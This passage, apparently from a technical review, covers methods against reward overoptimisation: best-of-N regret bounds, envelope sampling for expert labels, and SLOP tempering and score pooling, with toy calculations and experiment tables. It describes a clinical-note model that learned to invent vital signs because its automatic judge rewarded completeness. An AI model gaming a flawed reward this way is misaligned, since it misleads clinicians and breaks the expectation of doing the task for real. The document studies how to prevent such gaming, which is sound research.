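By their measures, the regret of best-of-N is at most about Nε_pw + e(N), ignoring logarithms. They also prove that on some problems no selection rule can achieve regret below the minimum of Mε_pw + e(M) over all M, so best-of-N with the right N is close to optimal.

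They too propose a remedy for large N, picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. This rule can't multiply any output's probability by much more than M, however large the pool is. With M = 5 and a large pool, it returns C three quarters of the time and D one quarter, for an average true reward of 1.5. With M = 20 it returns only D, so M needs tuning just as N did. They report no experiments.

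The choice between the two analyses depends on how bad the worst outputs can be. Under win rate, a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. If D's true reward were −100 instead of −1, neither ε_pw nor any method's win rate would change, but the average true reward would fall sharply. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward. Their win-rate result is reassuring for chatbots competing on style and helpfulness, but much less so where a rare output can do serious harm.

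### Envelope sampling

Dandapanthula and colleagues try to repair the reward before anyone optimises against it. Experts can label a few outputs, and a developer uses the labels to correct the automatic judge. The final model is still a tilted distribution, but with the corrected reward. Their method changes the distribution that supplies the outputs for labelling.

Labelling ordinary outputs of the reference model often misses the problem. In the toy case, eight such labels fail to include D two times in three. The envelope distribution instead covers every output that a plausible reward could make common:

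1. Take the distribution π* tilted by the current judge.
2. Consider every reward that differs from the judge's by a correction with a standard deviation of at most τ under π* and a range of at most S. Each of these rewards has its own tilted distribution.
3. Give each output the highest probability it has under any of those distributions, and rescale the results to sum to one.

For an output with probability s under π*, the value before rescaling is

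s / [s + (1 − s) exp(−d/β)], where d is the smaller of S and τ/√(s(1 − s)).

Rejection sampling draws from the envelope, with the model trained on the current judge as proposal. It accepts an output with probability

exp(−S/β) / [s + (1 − s) exp(−d/β)].

When d equals S, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s + s exp(S/β)). The step therefore accepts nearly every output much rarer than exp(−S/β) and rejects most of the common ones. The overall acceptance rate is exp(−S/β) times the sum of the values in step 3.

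In the toy case with β = 1, S = 3 and τ = 1.5, the corrections include the one needed for D. The envelope gives the four outputs probabilities of 0.225, 0.251, 0.264 and 0.260, and the acceptance rate is 0.17. With eight labels, the chance of missing D falls to 9%. The acceptance rate can be far lower. In one simulation with five outputs, each accepted sample would have taken about 240,000 proposals. For such cases, Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest adding a bonus to the reward and training a model to produce the envelope directly.

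They prove a bound on the final model's shortfall on J, computed with the true reward. The shortfall is at most 1/(2β) times the variance of the remaining reward error on the labelling distribution, times a coverage factor. The envelope minimises the largest value this factor can take. The proof assumes that the true reward and the corrected one both lie within the chosen range of the judge. They admit that this usually can't be verified.

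In the trivia task at β = 0.25, the error rate was still 33.5% after 256 labels on the reference model's answers. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%.

A second experiment trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor's visits. The automatic judge rewarded completeness, including vital signs, so inventing a blood pressure raised the score. A stronger language model stood in for the physicians and labelled eight notes, and another rewrote the judge's instructions from those labels. After 128 training updates, the results were:

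| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the reference model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The acceptance step contributed little to the benefit in the clinical task. With labels on plain samples from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for reference-model labels. The sampler aimed to accept 80% of proposals, so the envelope samples were nearly the same as the plain ones. Most of the benefit came from labelling the kinds of output that the flawed reward encourages. In simulations, the envelope's reweighting did help when the judge overrated several rare outputs to different degrees.

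### Adjusting the reference model and pooling scores

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, keep the reward model but change how much each part of the tilt counts. Their target is proportional to

p(y|x)^α × exp(b r(x,y)).

The usual target has α = 1 and b = 1/β. A larger α favours outputs with high probability under the reference model, and with α = 0 the target doesn't depend on that probability. The sampling method is soft best-of-n, with b r(x,y) + (α − 1) log p(y|x) in place of r(x,y)/β.

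A larger α helps if overrated outputs tend to be rare under the reference model, but it also lowers the probability of good outputs that are rare. In the toy case with b = 1, raising α from 1 to 2 cuts D's probability from 0.293 to 0.071. But C is fairly rare too, and its probability falls from 0.323 to 0.234, so the average true reward drops from 0.88 to 0.81. With α = 1.5 the average is 0.90, slightly better than with α = 1.

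Wang and colleagues therefore choose α and b using prompts with known correct answers, and they allow b to be negative. In a test on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, they built an artificial reward that favoured the correct answer at a chosen rate. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, a negative b let the method use it as evidence of which answers were wrong. With b restricted to zero or above, the method matched the reference model's own accuracy of 63.4%.

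The same formula can combine several models by adding their scores with separate weights. On grade-school mathematics, Wang and colleagues pooled the average token log-probabilities of four small language models, with no trained reward model among them. One model wrote up to 200 candidates per question, and 200 solved questions set the weights:

| Model writing the candidates | Alone | Best best-of-N baseline | Weighted pool, sampled | Weighted pool, highest score |
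|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

In the first two rows, the calibration put by far the largest weight on Phi-3.5-mini, so much of the gain came from a stronger model judging a weaker one's answers. Phi-3.5-mini answering alone did better than any pool in the first three rows.

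Calibration assumes that the reward model makes the same kinds of errors on later prompts as on the calibration prompts. Pooling also requires the models to make different errors from one another. Wang and colleagues work this out for two-answer questions with normally distributed scores. If one model is right 84% of the time, pooling four equally good models with independent errors raises accuracy to 98%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling four models raises it to only 90%, and adding more cannot raise it above 92%. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons probably share many errors, and no choice of weights can remove an error that all of them make.
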